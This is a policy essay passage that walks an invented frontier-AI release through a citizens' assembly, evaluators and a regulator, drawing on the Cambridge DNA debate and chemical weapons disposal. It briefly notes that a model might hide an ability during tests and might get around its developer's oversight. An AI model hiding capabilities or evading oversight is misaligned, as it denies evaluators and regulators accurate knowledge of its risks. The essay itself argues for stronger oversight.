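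The board met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the technique, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under federal guidelines with extra precautions, the most important being the use of a weak strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report in Harvard's student newspaper, found that scientists on opposite sides admired the board's work. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson supported the research, and his one reservation was that the precautions were strict enough for a more dangerous class of experiment.

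The council wrote the recommendations into city law. According to the National Library of Medicine, the rules went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring safety training for laboratory workers and places for technicians on the universities' review boards. Those places gave technicians, the people most likely to spill something, a say in how to prevent spills.

The Cambridge case shows that lay people can judge a technical dispute well enough to satisfy scientists who disagree. It is weaker evidence for choosing people by lottery, because Sullivan picked the members and one of them already knew a lot about infections. The members also took the rule about weak bacteria from a University of Michigan study. Members chosen at random would probably depend more on their advisers, so the assembly in the invented case has a budget to hire its own experts, whom neither the developer nor the regulator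 can dismiss.

Five months is also a long time in AI development. If an assembly began learning about AI only when a developer announced a model, the model might be finished before the members understood the issues. A standing assembly avoids this by doing its slowest work once and using the results for every model. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a much slower transition, with mandatory compliance beginning only after two years and the last of four phases after six. This would let regulators gain experience, but developers could release several generations of models before the rules covered them all.

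### Consulting people while the developer prepares

Eight weeks before training, the developer publishes its list of threats and the tests it plans to run. Suppose 400 people and groups respond, but they make only 30 distinct points. The developer answers each point once. Twenty-seven are already on the list or too vague to test. The regulator tells the developer to add the other three. In one of them, a union of engineers describes a way to disable water treatment plants.

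The developer can use these weeks to prepare data and computers, so the consultation need not delay anything. Similarly, when the board in Cambridge reported, the council extended the ban by 30 days. This did not delay Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but it did hold up work at MIT, which had laboratories waiting. An outside review of a plan can therefore cause much less delay than a review of a finished system.

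If developers worry that publishing the plan would help competitors, they can leave out the model's size and design. People can notice a missing threat without knowing either. The developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do, so the list of threats has to stay open to revision throughout training.

### A threshold crossed in week ten

Training lasts 16 weeks, and the evaluators in this invented case test the model every two weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already provides for testing models during development as well as before deployment. The evaluators can't organise a new trial with human novices each time, so for cyberattacks they use a quick automated test in which the model tries to break into 20 practice networks without help. The regulator has set the threshold at ten networks.

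If a quick test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless model has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm over eight rounds. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the result cuts the chance of a mistaken long pause to about 2%. But if each test catches a real crossing 90% of the time, both will catch it only 81% of the time, so the evaluators will miss more real crossings in any one round.

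How to balance these errors is partly a value judgement, which the assembly made in advance. Training stops for two days after one alarm, while the evaluators run the second test, and for up to 14 days if that test confirms the result. False alarms would delay a harmless training run by less than a day on average. If the second test wrongly clears a dangerous model, the evaluators have another chance to catch it two weeks later.

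In week ten the model breaks into 11 networks, and in the second test it breaks into 12. Training stops. The developer may keep the model but cannot train it or let anyone except the evaluators use it. The developer asks to resume at once because it plans to add filters for customers' requests before release. The evaluators reply that such filters would not stop someone who stole the model's weights, or stop the model from attacking a network on its own. The developer moves the weights to a more secure system and cuts the model's access to the internet. On day 11 the regulator lets training continue, with weekly tests.

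*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older commentary, objects to this kind of rule because a developer that stops only after a model crosses a critical threshold has already created the dangerous model. It suggests stopping when further development could plausibly cross the threshold. The regulator could partly solve this problem by adding an earlier alarm. If the score has never risen by more than three networks between rounds, an alarm at seven should give some warning. But past scores cannot guarantee a warning, because an ability may improve suddenly or the model may hide it during tests. The regulator therefore also needs the power to order the developer to return to an earlier version and delete the later one.

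### Watching tests that nobody can publish

The full assembly cannot see everything the evaluators see, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous detail, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 100 members and about 6% with six. The assembly therefore draws six of its members by lot to sign confidentiality agreements and watch the tests.

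The US Army tried a version of this when choosing how to destroy chemical weapons. It originally wanted to burn them, but people living near the storage sites objected. Congress froze funds for plants in Kentucky and Colorado and told the Army to demonstrate at least two alternatives to burning. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) describes the dialogue that followed, in which 32 participants from the affected communities and states met 13 times over five years. They helped write technical and social criteria for comparing the alternatives.

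The Army ranked the technologies in closed meetings. A few participants signed confidentiality agreements and watched, but did not vote. They could not tell the others exactly what had happened, only whether the process had seemed legitimate. According to the chair of Kentucky's citizens' commission, they wanted to make sure officials did not "tweak" the proposed criteria.

Published accounts credit the dialogue with rebuilding trust and increasing public acceptance. Kornelly (2015), a member of Colorado's commission, told diplomats in *Presentation to 20th Conference of States Parties (CSP)* that the programme had let communities choose between incineration and other methods. Much of the praise comes from participants, but the programme also finished its work. The Department of War reports that the country destroyed over 30,000 metric tons of chemical agent.

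American criminal courts let lay people see secret evidence directly. Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains that jurors do not need security clearances to see classified information, although defence lawyers generally do. A judge can also replace a secret document with a neutral summary if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge rejects the summary and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge must usually dismiss the charges.

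The same penalty applies in the invented case. The 94 members who have not signed confidentiality agreements receive a summary that the evaluators have checked. The developer may refuse to allow an adequate summary of a safeguard, but the regulator must then assume that the safeguard does not work.

The timing of requests also matters. While a US privacy oversight board was studying a surveillance programme, it asked officials to make secret information public, and they agreed to more than 90% of its requests. The Federation of American Scientists' *When the Administration Asks Itself to Declassify* notes that this happened before the board finished its report, so the decisions could not depend on whether officials liked its conclusions. The assembly's six observers likewise submit their requests before giving their views on the tests.

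Secrecy still limits what they can do. They can confirm that the evaluators followed the agreed method, but they may miss a subtle flaw in it, and they cannot describe the method to an independent expert who might notice the flaw. After months with the evaluators, they may also come to share their assumptions. Replacing two of the six every four months would help, but more people would then know the secrets.

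### Internal use before release

When training ends, the developer's staff want to start using the model, partly to help build the next one. The public will not see it for weeks or months, but some of the most serious risks may begin at this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment process to models the company has deployed externally. It covers only some cases of internal use, and in those cases only the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight.

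In the invented case, the developer must wait 14 days before general internal use of the model. Amodei says Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In the invented case, however, outsiders examine the model during the wait, and the regulator can extend it.

The paperwork should not take long, because developers already produce much of it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal group reviews both, judges the residual risk and advises the company's leaders. The evaluators and the six observers could receive the same reports on the same day.

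Internal use is harder to define, since someone has to use a model to test it and a developer could call almost anything a test. The regulator therefore lets 50 named employees use the model during the 14 days but forbids them to use it to write code for its successor. Evaluators can easily check this rule if they can see the logs, but they may not find a copy that the developer runs somewhere else. To learn of such a copy, the regulator would depend on employees willing to report it.

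### When the assembly and the evaluators disagree

The developer now has a 30-day review before release. The evaluators' best estimate is that the model would add a 1-in-150,000 chance of the attack each year, which is within the tolerance of 1 in 100,000. They recommend release. The assembly spends a weekend reviewing the summary and objects by 71 votes to 29.

The reason is the uncertainty described in the summary. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the evaluators are only about 63% confident that the true risk is within the limit. Most members had assumed that the limit would hold even if the experts were somewhat wrong. Neither group made a mistake, because the assembly recommended a limit without specifying how confident anyone had to be that the risk was within it, and the evaluators used their best estimate.

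The regulator asks the assembly to choose a level of confidence, and the assembly chooses 90%. The developer strengthens its safeguards until the best estimate falls to 1 in 600,000, at which point the evaluators are about 93% confident that the model meets the limit. The regulator approves the release two weeks late. The developer can fairly complain that it had followed the rules as they stood. Later developers will know about the 90% rule before they start, but this release was delayed because the assembly had not set a confidence level earlier.

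Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. This division works here once people recognise that the required level of confidence is a value judgement. It also suggests how to handle doubts about the estimate itself, which might arise if a witness gives the members a frightening account of a blackout. The members can make the regulator pay a second team to check the estimate within 14 days, but they cannot replace it with their own number.

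The evaluators might also find that a model exceeds the limit when most assembly members want to release it, for example because it could help develop cancer drugs. The assembly may then ask the legislature for a looser limit on later models, but it cannot exempt this one, because every developer would then seek an exemption by appealing to patients' needs. This rule will sometimes delay useful medicines, although the regulator can reduce the harm by giving vetted hospital researchers access to the model.

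Sahoo and Chhawacharia would give participants more power. They recommend public comment for low-risk systems, citizen panels for medium-risk ones, and binding decisions by groups of stakeholders with vetoes for high-risk ones. A veto would make the developer listen to a patients' group that wanted to block a release, but the stakeholders they list also include industry, which could just as easily veto a safeguard. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives. In the invented case, the regulator can overrule the assembly but must publish its reasons, which a court can review.

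### An incident three months after release

A water company reports that AI agents have entered its control system. Six hours later, the regulator orders the developer to stop the model from connecting to outside networks. The assembly has already approved this measure for up to 14 days when essential services are attacked. Because hospitals also use the model, the assembly has ruled out shutting it down completely in the first 24 hours unless people are in immediate danger.

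Engineers investigate the cause without the assembly, and by the fourth day they have established that criminals used a stolen customer account. On the seventh day, the regulator restores the connection, with stricter checks on accounts that suddenly change how they use the model.

A biotechnology accident shows why someone other than the company should do this work. In 1982 a technician at the Cambridge company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically modified bacteria down a sink. Scheffler recounts that Biogen assured the public that the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president still ended up taking water samples from sewers and answering pointed questions from city officials. An independent team would have been better placed to reassure people, especially since Biogen was then negotiating with the city over a larger plant.

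Kentucky's citizens' commission has tried to set emergency limits in advance. The state's plant for destroying chemical weapons would produce a hazardous liquid, and the commission strongly opposed sending it elsewhere for treatment. Still, according to the National Academies report, the commission and its advisory board wrote down when they would accept this as a last resort. They would do so only if the plant could not treat the liquid fast enough, managers had considered every feasible remedy, and any remedy would be impossible or require a long shutdown. Even then, the plant could send away only what it could not treat or store.

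The commission could not yet say how full the storage tanks should be before shipments began. It also worried that planning for shipments would make them easier to choose. The same could happen with AI if officials came to treat every permitted emergency measure as routine. The commission's leaders said they had "no authority to do anything" but that the way they worked gave them some influence. The invented assembly has more authority, since the legislature has adopted its limits.

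The assembly has agreed on a default for events it did not foresee. The regulator may take any step it can reverse, but the step lapses after seven days unless a committee of assembly members renews it. This default would be too slow only if the right response were irreversible, such as deleting a model, and even then the regulator could isolate the model first.

### Reviewing what everyone did

Six months after release, the assembly reviews the regulator, the evaluators and the developer. About half its members joined after it set the limits, so the members are not judging only their own work.

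People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was obvious. The members therefore first receive only what was known six hours after the water company's report, and vote on whether the regulator's order was reasonable. They then learn that the cause was a stolen account, and vote again. If 80 of them approve the order in the first vote and only 45 in the second, they can see how much hindsight has affected them.

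The assembly's members conclude that the regulator kept to its limits, but that the developer had received two complaints about stolen accounts in the month before the attack and had not passed them on. They recommend a duty to report such complaints within three days. The developer has 30 days to respond, and the legislature must vote on the recommendation by a fixed date. If the legislature votes no, the assembly can only publish its disagreement.

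### People in other countries

The model has users in more than 100 countries, and people who never use it are also exposed to its risks. None of these users or non-users could enter the lottery. The American chemical weapons programme offers one encouraging and one discouraging lesson about people in this position.

At first, many opponents of incineration in Kentucky wanted to ship the weapons elsewhere, such as to Utah. After they talked to people in Utah, their coalition began to support treating the weapons where they were. One participant said that considering Utah's side had "fundamentally changed" what they were trying to do. Later, communities in Ohio and Delaware resisted taking treated waste from a site in Indiana, and it went to Port Arthur, Texas. People there objected too, but they lacked political influence, according to the leaders of the Kentucky commission.

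In the invented case, the regulator pays for smaller assemblies in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya, which receive the same summary and meet on the same weekend. The Kenyan assembly asks how well the safeguards work in Swahili. The evaluators had tested mostly in English, where the safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests. They now find that the safeguards block only 70% in Swahili. An attacker in any country could write in Swahili, so the assembly's question helps protect people everywhere.

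The foreign assemblies can ask questions that the regulator must answer, but they cannot change the tolerance. A treaty could give them that power. Some people have tried to build global bodies without a treaty. *Malleable Morality* describes how a citizens' jury on genome editing in Australia led to a call for a global assembly on the subject. Patel and Wilson wrote in 2025 that the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly planned to begin discussing AI in early 2026. Until such a body has some power over the countries that build frontier models, most of the people at risk can only advise.

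### Developers that do not take part

The review adds 44 days to the developer's schedule, 14 before internal use and 30 before release. The pause in training adds another 11 days, and the developer's weak safeguards add 14. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

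A domestic rival gains nothing, because it has to follow the same rules. A foreign rival might gain time, but less than the full 69 days. Only the 25 days lost before internal use hold up the developer's research. After that, staff can use the model to help build the next one, so a delay in public release costs the developer revenue but does not slow its research. If this happened with four models in a row, the developer would lose 100 days, which is more than half of a six-month lead and a loss few governments would accept lightly.

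Cambridge's rules did not drive its biotechnology industry away, although some scientists and companies avoided them. Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, carried out important experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home. But Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980, and went ahead with construction after the city revised its rules in 1981. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive noted that Cambridge had already had its battle over regulation, while the neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up on the site after meeting 200 worried residents and eventually settled in Cambridge. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

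Biogen accepted inspections and fees, but it refused to risk its investment on a permit that the city would reconsider every year. The invented case therefore sets a deadline for each stage and lets an approval stand unless new evidence appears.

The comparison with Cambridge has limits. Its universities would probably have attracted companies under almost any rules, whereas AI developers can find what they need in several countries. A company that moved its bacteria to another state also moved most of the risk there, but a dangerous AI model released abroad could harm people at home just as easily as one released domestically.

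The regulator could require foreign developers to go through the same process before selling their models in the country. Frazier's proposal relies on a similar incentive, since developers that ignored his council would lose federal contracts. Neither measure would stop an attacker from downloading a model that a foreign developer had published for free.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination. If he is right, the process in the invented case could make one country's models safer, but its government would still have to negotiate a slowdown with other countries.
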